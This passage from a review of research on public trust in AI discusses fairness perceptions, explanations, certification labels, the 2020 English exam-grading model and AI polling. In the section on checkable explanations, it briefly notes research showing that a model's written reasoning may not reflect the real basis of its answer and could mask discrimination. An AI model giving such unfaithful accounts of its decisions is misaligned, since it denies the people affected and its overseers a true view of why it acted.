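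Eight of the ten applicants had repaid their loans, but four of those eight were wrongly predicted to default. The predictions were therefore right for six of the ten applicants, whoever had supposedly made them. The four errors affected two men and two women in the unbiased version, while in the biased version they affected all four women who had repaid but none of the men.

Participants answered questions on five-point scales after each applicant and again at the end. The table shows how much lower the model's ratings were than the analyst's, in standard deviations.

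| Question | After each applicant | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Is the predictor accurate? | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Are its predictions fair? | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Are they understandable? | 0.31 (could be zero) | 0.41 |
| Would you trust it to decide on real loans? (At the end: should your bank employ it?) | 0.34 | 0.53 |

These differences are modest. If the ratings followed a bell curve, then about 59% of the time a random person who had judged the analyst would give a higher fairness rating than a random person who had judged the model. A figure of 50% would mean no difference. For the question about the bank, the figure would be about 65%.

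People judging the model and people judging the analyst gave similar ratings until they saw the first error. Both groups then lowered their ratings, but those judging the model lowered theirs further. *Algorithm Aversion* reported a similar reaction to visible errors, but here the reaction extended to fairness. When the predictor was biased, perceived fairness fell 0.43 standard deviations more for the model than for the analyst after the first error. When the predictor was unbiased, none of the differences was statistically significant.

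Mok and colleagues conclude that people punish a biased machine more than a biased human. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall gap, because each of the four conditions had only about 45 people and the estimates for the unbiased predictor were in the same direction. One wrong prediction about a woman is also little evidence of bias against women, so participants may have been reacting to something else.

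At the end, people rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. The unbiased predictor identified half of the women who would repay and the biased one identified none, but the word "analyst" seems to have offset this difference. Two people who saw the biased analyst praised its fairness in their written comments. Of the comments the researchers could classify, 25% of those about the analyst contained praise, compared with 6% of those about the model.

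More recent experiments have also attributed the same content to a person or a machine, with mixed results. Landes and colleagues' participants rated moral advice as more reliable when they thought a philosopher had written it. Antoniou's participants judged answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour those they believed came from a person. Neither experiment closely replicates the loan study, because neither was about the fairness of a decision.

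The task probably matters too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 American experiment by Min Kyung Lee in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions about work schedules to be similarly fair. They thought algorithmic decisions about hiring and evaluating workers were less fair than human ones, because they believed algorithms lacked intuition and found it dehumanising for a machine to evaluate people.

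### Which kind of fairness people want

A system usually can't satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once, so several researchers have asked the public which definition to prefer. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) found that the simplest definition, statistical parity (equal selection rates), came closest to people's judgements in two scenarios. People still preferred it after the researchers explained the more complicated alternatives.

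Other studies have found different preferences. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in one study of bail decisions preferred equal false positive rates. In a study of child maltreatment, they wanted both true and false positive rates to be equal, and in studies of lending, they favoured decisions that took account of how likely each applicant was to repay. Preferences may well depend on the setting, since a wrong bail decision does a different kind of harm from a wrong child protection decision.

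People's judgements also depend on why two groups get different results. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a program for detecting cancer in two racial groups, A and B. In one question, a model trained only on Group A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Group B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems, each trained on both groups:

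| System | Accuracy for Group A | Accuracy for Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 88% | 78% |

When participants had no information about the separate models, or when those models were equally accurate, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both groups. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave System 3 the highest average rating. Its lead over System 2 was statistically reliable, but its lead over System 1 was less certain.

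This result is strange because System 1 is as good as System 3 for Group A and better for Group B. Tong and colleagues suggest that people judged the final system by how far its accuracy departed from that of the separate models. Participants may also have doubted that System 1 was possible.

The amount of training data also seemed to matter. When Group A had more data and higher accuracy, people showed no clear preference among the three systems. When Group A had more data but lower accuracy, they more clearly preferred to keep the difference in accuracy, perhaps because a lack of data could not explain it. By this reasoning, people would object more to a melanoma classifier's poor results on dark skin if its developers had collected too few photographs. But most participants had some background in computing, and the researchers kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey, so the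 public might answer differently.

These studies examined fairness but don't show whether it affects trust. Lima and colleagues asked 1,193 Americans about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview or helped courts decide on bail. Some participants read that the algorithm treated similar people alike regardless of group, some that it favoured historically privileged groups, and some that it favoured historically marginalised ones. The rest read nothing about how it treated groups.

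People trusted the even-handed algorithm more than one that favoured either kind of group. But in the hiring experiment, the researchers do not report that people trusted it more than an algorithm with no description. The even-handed description did raise ratings of fairness and support, so perhaps people already assumed some fairness when deciding whether to trust the algorithm. In the bail experiment, people trusted the even-handed algorithm more than the one with no description.

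Participants were divided over algorithms that favour marginalised groups. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted such an algorithm more. In bail decisions, non-white participants trusted it more than white participants did. A developer who built this preference into a system would therefore raise some people's trust and lower other people's.

The researchers told participants how the algorithm treated each group. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't tell from it whether the system treats groups alike. The experiments show that people care about fairness, but a fairer system will not gain much trust if the people affected can't see that it is fairer.

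### "Reducing a human being to a percentage"

Some people object to algorithmic decisions because they think the program doesn't account for each person's individual circumstances, an objection unrelated to differences between groups.

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, interviewed 19 people in Britain about fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, frozen their bank account, or removed them from an overbooked flight. Participants thought aloud as they judged each case.

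The participant whose words gave the paper its title complained that the program ignored a man's actual ability or success. Another pointed out that a candidate for promotion might do well where a similar employee had done badly, because something else could have caused the earlier failure. A third said there was "no sense of negotiation". Participants also disliked decisions based on things people can't change, such as their gender or birthplace.

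Some of these complaints also apply to human credit analysts, who judge applicants by what similar borrowers have done. But better scores would not resolve them, because a program could be accurate, well calibrated and equally good for every group and still give a rejected applicant no chance to explain that illness had caused a missed payment.

Not every participant objected. One accepted that a young man should pay more for car insurance because young men have more accidents. The same participant found it hard to judge a computer's decisions morally, because a computer just does what it is told. Another approved of a refusal that stated how much more income the applicant would have needed.

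Psychologists who study justice separate the fairness of an outcome from the fairness of the process that led to it. In an online study of 325 people, Binns and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.69) between thinking the process was fair and thinking the person deserved the outcome. The correlation between understanding the process and thinking it was fair was lower, at 0.40. These correlations don't show which judgement influenced the other.

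People also object less to unfair decisions that benefit them. In a study cited by Mok and colleagues, this was true even when the algorithm was obviously biased against a demographic group. Self-interest can't explain the objections in the British interviews, because the participants were judging decisions about fictional people. But the cases offered no appeal or human review, so the interviews can't show whether either would have satisfied the participants.

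### What explanations change

Researchers often assume that people will trust a system more if it explains its decisions. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) survey experiments on this subject in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* and describe the results as mixed. One reason is that an explanation can give people grounds to doubt a system as well as to trust it. For example, if a map of the image regions that influenced a diagnosis highlighted the ruler beside a lesion, people would have reason to doubt the system.

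Explanations can affect how much people say they trust a system, how often they follow it, and how good their decisions are. Suppose a classifier labels 100 lesions as cancerous or harmless and gets 80 right. Because there are only two labels, a doctor who rejects a wrong one reaches the right answer. The table shows what might happen with two kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Right results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Total accepted | Correct final decisions |
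|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive | 70 | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Exposes errors | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation increases the doctor's reliance on the classifier the most but does not improve her decisions. Researchers who measured only how often she agreed with the classifier would pick the wrong explanation.

More explainable systems are trusted only slightly more on average. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. The paper's estimate of that spread suggests that the true correlation is between about zero and nearly 0.4 in most settings. The average also combines very different kinds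 of evidence, since 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation.

Explanations may increase trust by making people feel that they understand a system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations to accompany charts about how an AI system worked. With the written explanations, the 128 participants reported more understanding (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more trust (by 0.39). Statistically, the increase in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust. But people can feel that they understand something when they don't, and someone in a generous mood might rate both higher.

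Studies of people's decisions are less encouraging. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI system's advice but did not make their decisions more accurate. Suresh and colleagues' videos about their image-recognition system had a similar effect.

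People may also follow a system they say they distrust. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022), 694 people who screen job applications compared two fictional résumés, one suitable for the job and one not. They reported trusting a human expert's recommendations more than an algorithm's. Yet they favoured the unsuitable candidate when the algorithm recommended that candidate, a risk that asking them about their trust would not have revealed.

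### Explaining a system's bias

Daish and colleagues tested whether explanations could make people's own decisions fairer. Their 48 participants, half Black and half white, decided whether to grant parole to people in profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

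Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. But the average gap in their accuracy between Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.1 points when they saw the charts. The researchers conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer.

The number of decisions may also explain the result. Participants made 8 alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. When working alone, each person judged only four Black and four white candidates, so one more error in either group lowered accuracy for that group by 25 percentage points. Even someone with no bias would usually be more accurate for one group than the other. If that person has a 60% chance of being right about each candidate, the expected gap in accuracy is the average of |*X* − *Y*| ÷ *n*, where *X* and *Y* are the numbers of right decisions in two groups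 of *n* candidates.

| Condition | Decisions | Observed gap | Gap expected with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The number of decisions is therefore enough to produce most of the improvement, and the observed gap was not larger in any condition than the gap expected from unbiased people. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions in a simulation they ran before the experiment, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation. A fairer test would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition.

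### Explanations that people can check

An explanation can help someone find an error only if they can check it against something they know or can look up. A doctor can see whether a coloured map on an image highlights the lesion or a ruler, and a student can look up a chatbot's references. But if a bank tells an applicant that existing debts lowered their score by seven points, the applicant can't tell whether seven is reasonable or whether the program calculated the score that way.

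The purpose of an explanation determines what someone needs to check. If a language model solves a maths problem, a reader can check each step, and it doesn't matter whether the model found the answer that way. If the model rejects a job applicant, an explanation is useful only if it gives the real reason. Atf and Lewis cite research showing that a model's written steps may not be the actual basis for its answer, so a sensible-looking explanation could hide discrimination.

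Earlier experiments fit this distinction, although none tested it directly. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, longer explanations only made readers more confident. But in Kim, Liao and colleagues' study, where participants could follow links to sources, they did better when the system's answers expressed uncertainty. Landes and colleagues' participants were put off by absurd reasons, which people could recognise as absurd without special knowledge.

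Binns and colleagues compared four styles of explanation for decisions. One described a similar past case. Another said how different a person's details would have to be to change the result, which may be the most useful explanation for that person. People who saw several styles for the same decision tended to rate it as less fair when the explanation described a past case. When each person saw only one style, the style made little difference to their ratings. Most people receive only one explanation for a decision, so changing its style may do little to make the decision seem fairer to them.

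### Two ways to read the evidence

These results could mean that people respond to things that should not matter. The best evidence is from the loan study, in which participants saw the model and the analyst get the same six predictions right but rated the model as less accurate. No concern about fair procedure can justify that rating. Two other findings fit this interpretation. People object less to bias when they benefit from it, and some explanations increase reliance without improving decisions.

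People may instead care about things the metrics leave out, such as a chance to state their case, a reason they can use, and a person who is accountable for the decision. The British interviews support this most directly. Lee's experiment fits too, because people accepted algorithms for scheduling but not for judging employees, where they may feel more need to be heard. People who reject equal accuracy because they think the groups differ for a legitimate reason are also considering something a fairness gap does not measure, even if they sometimes reach odd conclusions.

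Some findings fit either reading. In the loan study, the model and the analyst received similar ratings until the first error, which suggests that participants didn't simply dislike being judged by a machine. They may have assumed that an analyst would listen to an appeal, which matters most after a mistake. They may also have expected the model to repeat its mistake with every similar applicant, whereas an analyst might learn from it.

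Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculations did little to change the residents' opinion of the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it. Knowing who made the tool can help people judge whether someone had a motive to distort the calculations, but it doesn't show that the calculations are right.

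An experiment could separate the two readings by varying whether a model or an analyst makes the decision and whether the applicant can appeal to a named person. If people mainly want a hearing, they should rate a model with an appeal process above an analyst without one. If they are mostly reacting to the word "model", the appeal process should make little difference.

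## How trust reaches people who cannot check a system themselves

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged one system that a researcher showed them. Outside the laboratory, AI programs sort job applications and set insurance prices for people who often don't know the programs exist. In *The Sanction of Authority*, Knowles and Richards (2021) argue that nobody could assess all these programs one by one, so public trust in AI can't be a sum of people's judgements about individual systems. They argue that it depends on whether people think somebody has AI under control.

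### From individual trust to public trust

Knowles and Richards think members of the public face obstacles at every step from perceived trustworthiness to trust to reliance. They lack the expertise to judge a system, may not know the risks, and usually have no choice about using it because a company or government has already decided for them. Their distrust therefore does little to improve the system. A shop loses sales when its customers stop trusting it, but a job applicant's distrust of hiring software doesn't directly reduce its sales, because the employer is the one who buys it.

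People can't inspect hospitals or banks either. Knowles and Richards explain trust in such institutions using the work of the sociologist Anthony Giddens. A patient trusts a stranger in a white coat because she assumes that medicine has rules, that somebody can punish doctors who break them, and that the coat means its wearer is a doctor. She can be wrong, as the patients of the unqualified psychiatrist Zholia Alemi were. In 2021, Knowles and Richards thought AI was weak in all three areas. Organisations had published many ethical principles but seldom explained how to apply them. Laws against discrimination covered AI, but opaque programs made them hard to enforce. There was also no agreed sign that a system was trustworthy.

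Developers have begun to document their AI systems' training data, test results and intended uses, and some people have compared these documents to the nutrition labels on food. Knowles and Richards doubt that ordinary citizens could use them that way. They think the documents should be written for expert auditors with the power to stop a bad system, and that citizens mainly need to know that such auditors exist and do their job. They also suggest that explaining an algorithm's workings to the public could reduce trust, by implying that people have to judge it for themselves.

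They offer no experiment to support that suggestion, and Atf and Lewis's review found that people on average trust a system slightly more when it is more explainable. But many of the studies it reviewed looked at people using a particular system, so they don't test the suggestion directly.

In *Fiduciary Responsibility*, Harper and Weber (2023) agree that public trust depends on institutions, but they want the public to see more of how institutions make decisions. They use a sociological theory in which people accept a risky technology if it brings a public benefit and the institution running it has competence and integrity. Accuracy tests are evidence only of competence. Harper and Weber argue that the Los Angeles police fell short on integrity when they used software to predict crime, and that people can't challenge an unfair decision if they can't find out how the institution made it.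 Knowles and Richards also want people to be able to bring lawsuits, but they expect experts to do most of the inspecting. That works only if the people affected trust the experts. An auditor appointed by the police is unlikely to reassure residents who distrust the police.

### How one person's judgement becomes another's evidence

Schlicker and colleagues' model of how people assess trustworthiness also covers people who never see the system. Each person judges the system from the available cues, and that judgement becomes a cue for the next person. This could go wrong, for example, with the melanoma classifier that does worse on dark skin.

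| Who judges | What they go by | What they pass on | Where error or interest can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Separate results for light and dark skin | A report of 93.5% accuracy overall | The developer wants to sell the classifier and chooses which figures to report |
| Auditor | The report, and perhaps some tests of their own | A pass, which earns the classifier a label | The auditor may depend on the developer for fees or access to data |
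| Doctor | The label | A recommendation to the patient | The doctor may assume the label covers accuracy on her own patients |
| Patient | The doctor's recommendation | Advice to friends and family | The patient can't tell how much the doctor knows about the classifier |

At the end of this chain, a patient with dark skin trusts a classifier that is wrong about one in five people like her. Nobody lied to her. The developer knew that accuracy differed by skin tone but averaged the results, so no one further along could recover the difference from the label.

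Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If the hospital, the doctor and a patients' group all recommend the classifier because they relied on the same label, the patient has only one piece of evidence in its favour, though she seems to have three.

How useful a label is depends on how often bad systems fail to get it. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 70 are good enough to deserve a label and 30 are not. A strict auditor passes all 70 good systems and 6 bad ones, so 70 of the 76 labelled systems (92%) are good. A lenient auditor passes all 70 good systems and 24 bad ones, so 70 of the 94 labelled systems (74%) are good, which is only slightly better than the 70% someone could expect without any label. The labels look the same in both cases, so if developers can choose their auditor, those with bad systems have a strong incentive to choose the lenient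 one.

### Trust in the people around a system

*Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) concludes that other people influenced interviewees' trust in AI more than the system's features did. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners, who develop AI systems or manage their development, and seven people subject to AI-assisted decisions. Of the second group, five had applied for jobs, one had applied for a loan, and one had sought access to a service.

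People who cannot check an AI system themselves may judge it by the people and organizations connected to it. Users may trust a system because they trust the team that built it, especially if they helped with the design. They may also rely on what other users say. One practitioner expected that if 90% of 10,000 users liked the AI's feedback, new users would tend to trust it. Decision subjects, the people affected by a system's decisions, may judge it by who uses it, such as the employer who screens their application, or by the company behind it. One interviewee said that people who loved Elon Musk's personality trusted Tesla's products for that reason, even when the products did not benefit them.

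The practitioners and decision subjects had different ideas about openness. Three practitioners stressed being transparent about how their team worked, for example in preparing data, but none of the decision subjects mentioned this. One decision subject saw little use in explanations, reasoning that anyone with time to study them could have made the decision without the AI.

These interviews are better evidence of what can influence trust than of how often it does. Some participants were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and only one decision subject talked about a company's leadership. None of the 14 participants took part as a user, so the claims about users are mostly practitioners' impressions of their customers. People may find it easier to describe their feelings about a company than the effect of an error rate they have never seen.

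Most interviewees thought a certificate would increase trust, but five of the seven decision subjects said it mattered who issued it. One practitioner wasn't convinced that certification would build trust at all.

### What certification labels do

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested a real label developed in Switzerland for digital services in general. To earn it, a company has to pass an outside audit on 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss residents, selected to match the population by age and gender.

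Each survey participant chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan) and one low-stakes scenario (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated the AI in both, learned about the label, and then rated the same AI again as though it had earned the label.

| Average rating, from 0 to 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
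| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label increased trust in both low-stakes and high-stakes scenarios, and somewhat more in the high-stakes ones. People still trusted a labelled system for hiring or diagnosis less than an unlabelled one for music or directions. The measured increases may be too large, because participants rated the same scenario twice with only the label shown in between and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the scenarios twice without seeing the label.

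The interviews show that the public may not understand a label's terms as its designers meant them. Eleven of the 12 interviewees said that the label's definition of security covered what they had in mind, but only two said so about fair user interaction. Some also noticed that the label gave no accuracy figure, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". They wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess.

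People respond to a label even when it isn't based on any assessment. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a red, yellow or green light that supposedly showed how well they met the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer had assigned the lights at random. Participants trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least, and they rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. People who knew more about AI responded to the lights more strongly, so their knowledge didn't protect them from a bad label. This doesn't show that participants were gullible, because they had no reason to suspect that the lights were meaningless.

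Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that someone had verified the system, although they understood this kind least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites research suggesting that labels increase trust only up to a certain point. That would fit the Swiss results, where the label made more difference in the scenarios people trusted less.

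A seal can also reduce trust. In an experiment with 757 participants, *Why So Skeptical?* found that people who were sceptical of a website seal became more mistrustful of the company displaying it.

Using a system can correct the trust that a misleading label creates. *Certified But Imperfect* reports an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, certificates at first increased trust and made people less watchful, but these effects shrank once people had used the system. A patient or job applicant never gets that experience, so the people who depend most on a label are also the least likely to find out that it was wrong.

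### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England, including A levels, which decide many university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to adjust them.

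The model first predicted how many students at a school would get each grade in a subject. It based this prediction on the school's results in recent years, adjusted for how well the new students had done in earlier exams compared with previous students. It then assigned the grades to students in the order their teacher had ranked them.

In one of Ofqual's examples, a school had entered 89 students for a subject over three years. Six had received an A* and four a U, which is a fail. A class of 30 with similar earlier results would therefore get about two A*s and one U, so the lowest-ranked student would probably fail even if the teacher expected everyone to pass. At a school where nobody had recently earned an A*, the best student would have little chance of getting one.

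Ofqual made an exception for very small groups, giving more weight to the teachers' grades because no statistical model could make reliable predictions for groups that small.

Ofqual tested several models on 2019 data, comparing how often they predicted a student's exact grade and whether their errors were related to students' sex, ethnicity or family background. The model it chose did well on these measures. When schools with fewer than 10 entrants were left out, its predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual found the model's accuracy comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, where two examiners may give the same work different grades. Differences between groups were mostly tiny. In English language exams for 16-year-olds, the model might underestimate the pass rate by more than one percentage point at only about 8%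 of schools, those with many more girls than average.

These figures assume that teachers ranked their students correctly, which nobody could check in 2020. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard for a student whose university place depends on getting an A rather than a B.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The table compares them with the teachers' grades, with numbers calculated from Ofqual's percentages.

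| Change from the teacher's grade | Share of A-level grades | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Down three grades or more | 0.2% | 1,400 |
| Down two grades | 3.3% | 23,700 |
| Down one grade | 35.6% | 255,700 |
| No change | 58.7% | 421,600 |
| Up one grade | 2.2% | 15,800 |

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages published the same day, emphasised that 96.4% of the grades matched the teacher's grade or differed from it by one. The same data show that the model lowered about 281,000 grades, or 39%.

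Students protested in the streets against "the algorithm", although it was a fairly simple statistical procedure. They objected mainly that a grade should reflect a student's own work, and these grades depended heavily on how other people at the same school had done in earlier years. They also said that the model favoured private schools, where small classes are more common. Ofqual's figures partly support this, since the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compared students from richer and poorer areas and found that the overall adjustments were similar, though students from richer areas lost more at grades A and A* and those from poorer areas lost more at the lower grades.

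Within days, the government and Ofqual agreed to change the grades. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, the calculated grades "did not command public confidence", and Ofqual told the exam boards to issue new ones. Students received their teacher's grade wherever it was higher than the calculated one.

The public and the statisticians each had a reasonable case. Students had an obvious reason to support the change, because nobody could lose from it. The teachers' grades were not clearly more accurate, and Ofqual had a good argument that using them would reward students whose teachers were generous. However, Ofqual's tests did not address the students' objection. They showed that the model was about as accurate for one group as for another, but they could not show that an able student at a weak school would get the grade she deserved, because the model had almost no information about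 her beyond her place in the ranking.

The case also fits Knowles and Richards's view of documentation. Ofqual had published its method, its tests and the results for different groups in great detail, but the model was still abandoned. Ofqual normally supervises the exam boards, but this time it had designed the model itself, so a doubtful student had no separate regulator to turn to for a second opinion.

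### Acceptable risk in the law

The European Union has tried to write trustworthiness into policy. The Commission's 2019 guidelines, which contain the seven requirements, describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but companies don't have to follow them. The EU's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and places most of its requirements on high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending. Providers of high-risk systems have to reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

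Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt criticise this approach in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), which examines the Commission's draft of the law. They argue that the EU has confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Experts can decide that a risk is acceptable without asking the people who bear it, and citizens' trust in institutions depends on much more than the size of a risk. After reviewing research on trust in AI in the public sector, they doubt that the law will produce the public trust the Commission promised.

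The exam grades illustrate Laux and colleagues' point. An error of one grade may have been acceptable to Ofqual, which was used to similar errors in marking, but not to a student who lost a university place. In the Act's defence, a law needs a standard that somebody can check, and no legislature could require a system to meet every citizen's personal standards. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that the Act will create trust more than it weakens the claim that the Act will reduce harm.

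The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as hiring, they would apply by December 2027 at the latest. The Act lets providers assess their own systems for most of these uses.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind. The audits may give the public an outside view of companies whose own assurances many people doubt. But the law covers model developers, so it will do little for someone who wants to know whether an employer's hiring program treated them fairly.

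### Reputation management or a reason to trust

Some critics think "trustworthy AI" is mainly a way for companies to protect their reputations. Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, dismissed it in 2019 as a marketing story invented by industry. Knowles and Richards similarly complain that much research on trust in AI treats distrust as an obstacle to selling the technology. If the aim is for people to adopt AI, a company can succeed by persuading or even tricking them, without improving its systems. Voluntary certificates have a similar weakness, since a company that expects to fail need not apply. Knowles and Richards think many companies certifying themselves would damage public trust.

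The experiments on labels support this criticism. In Pfeuffer's study, green lights increased trust in products that nobody had assessed, so a company could gain from a label even if it had not earned it.

Knowles and Richards still defend certification if it is based on a genuine audit. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS gave defendants a reason to distrust it that they could not have found alone, and a good audit can likewise give people a reason to trust a system.

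People who can't check a classifier can't check an audit of it either, so they have to decide whether to trust the auditor. An auditor is easier to assess than a classifier, because people can find out who pays it, whether it publishes its criteria, and whether it has ever refused or withdrawn a certificate. Knowles and Richards want regulators to announce publicly when they find a harmful system and stop its use. These announcements might well reduce trust in AI for a while, and Knowles and Richards don't test whether the benefit would outweigh this. Without such announcements, though, the public has little way to tell a strict auditor from a lenient one.

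## What surveys of the public measure and what they find

Public trust in AI may depend on whether people think somebody has it under control, and polling is the obvious way to find out what they think. Polls also reach people who have never used a chatbot and would never take part in an experiment. But most polls describe AI in a sentence or two and offer a short list of answers, and the results depend a good deal on how the description is worded and which answers are listed.

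### How an answer becomes a percentage

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys, by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed an online questionnaire. The survey measured trust by asking how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it. It found that 46% were at least somewhat willing, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither.

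The researchers describe 54% of people as wary of trusting AI, a figure that includes both the unwilling and the undecided. Grouping the undecided with the willing instead gives 65% who are willing or undecided. Among people who took a side, 57% were willing.

The same summary reports that 72% of people accept the use of AI. This figure includes people who chose "moderately", the middle of five answers, while the trust figure excludes the middle answer, so comparing the two doesn't show that many people accept AI without trusting it. Only 33% accepted AI "highly" or "completely", which is fewer than were willing to trust it.

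| What people reported | Share | Weakest answer that counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are technically able | 65% | Somewhat agree |
| AI systems are safe and ethical | 52% | Somewhat agree |
| AI systems are trustworthy (both of the above) | 58% | Somewhat agree |
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% | Somewhat willing |
| Accept the use of AI | 72% | Moderately |
| Feel optimistic about AI | 68% | Moderately |
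| Feel worried about AI | 61% | Moderately |

The first three rows measure perceived trustworthiness, and only the fourth measures trust. Gillespie and colleagues point out that relying on a system carries a risk that calling it trustworthy does not, so the fourth figure is usually lower. The first two rows are similar to performance trust and moral trust, and people again rated AI higher on performance.

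Percentages can also exaggerate a change. If ten people in every hundred moved from "somewhat willing" to "neither willing nor unwilling", the share willing to trust AI would fall by ten percentage points, but the average answer would fall by only 0.1 on the seven-point scale.

### Concern, excitement and the middle answer

Many polls ask how people feel about AI rather than whether they trust it. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American adults from 2026. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones, though the size of the difference varied with the question.

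In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose a middle answer. In March, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 people by telephone, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected it to do more good than harm.

The two polls found similar negative shares, but Quinnipiac's positive share was almost four times as large. Perhaps many people who choose a middle answer when one is available would lean towards a positive one if they had to take a side. The questions also differ in substance, since someone can feel more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

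The Melbourne survey asked about optimism and worry separately. It found that 68% of people were optimistic and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. People with both feelings have to weigh one against the other to answer Pew's question.

Survey questions can also be about a single danger. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. These answers show that the worry is widespread, but not how it compares with other worries or whether it affects how people use chatbots.

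Concern about AI is a poor measure of distrust. A person can worry about AI's effect on jobs and elections and still trust a program to translate a letter. In Gillespie and colleagues' statistical model of their survey answers, concern about the risks of AI was only weakly associated with trust (−0.08, in standard deviations), and expected benefits were more strongly associated with it (0.23).

Roser included only surveys that chose people at random and left out polls that anyone can sign up for, which can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Gillespie and colleagues recruited people through a commercial panel company and matched them to each country's population by age, gender and region. Matching makes a sample more representative, but people who join online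 panels may still feel differently about technology from people who don't.

### Health care, hiring and chatbots

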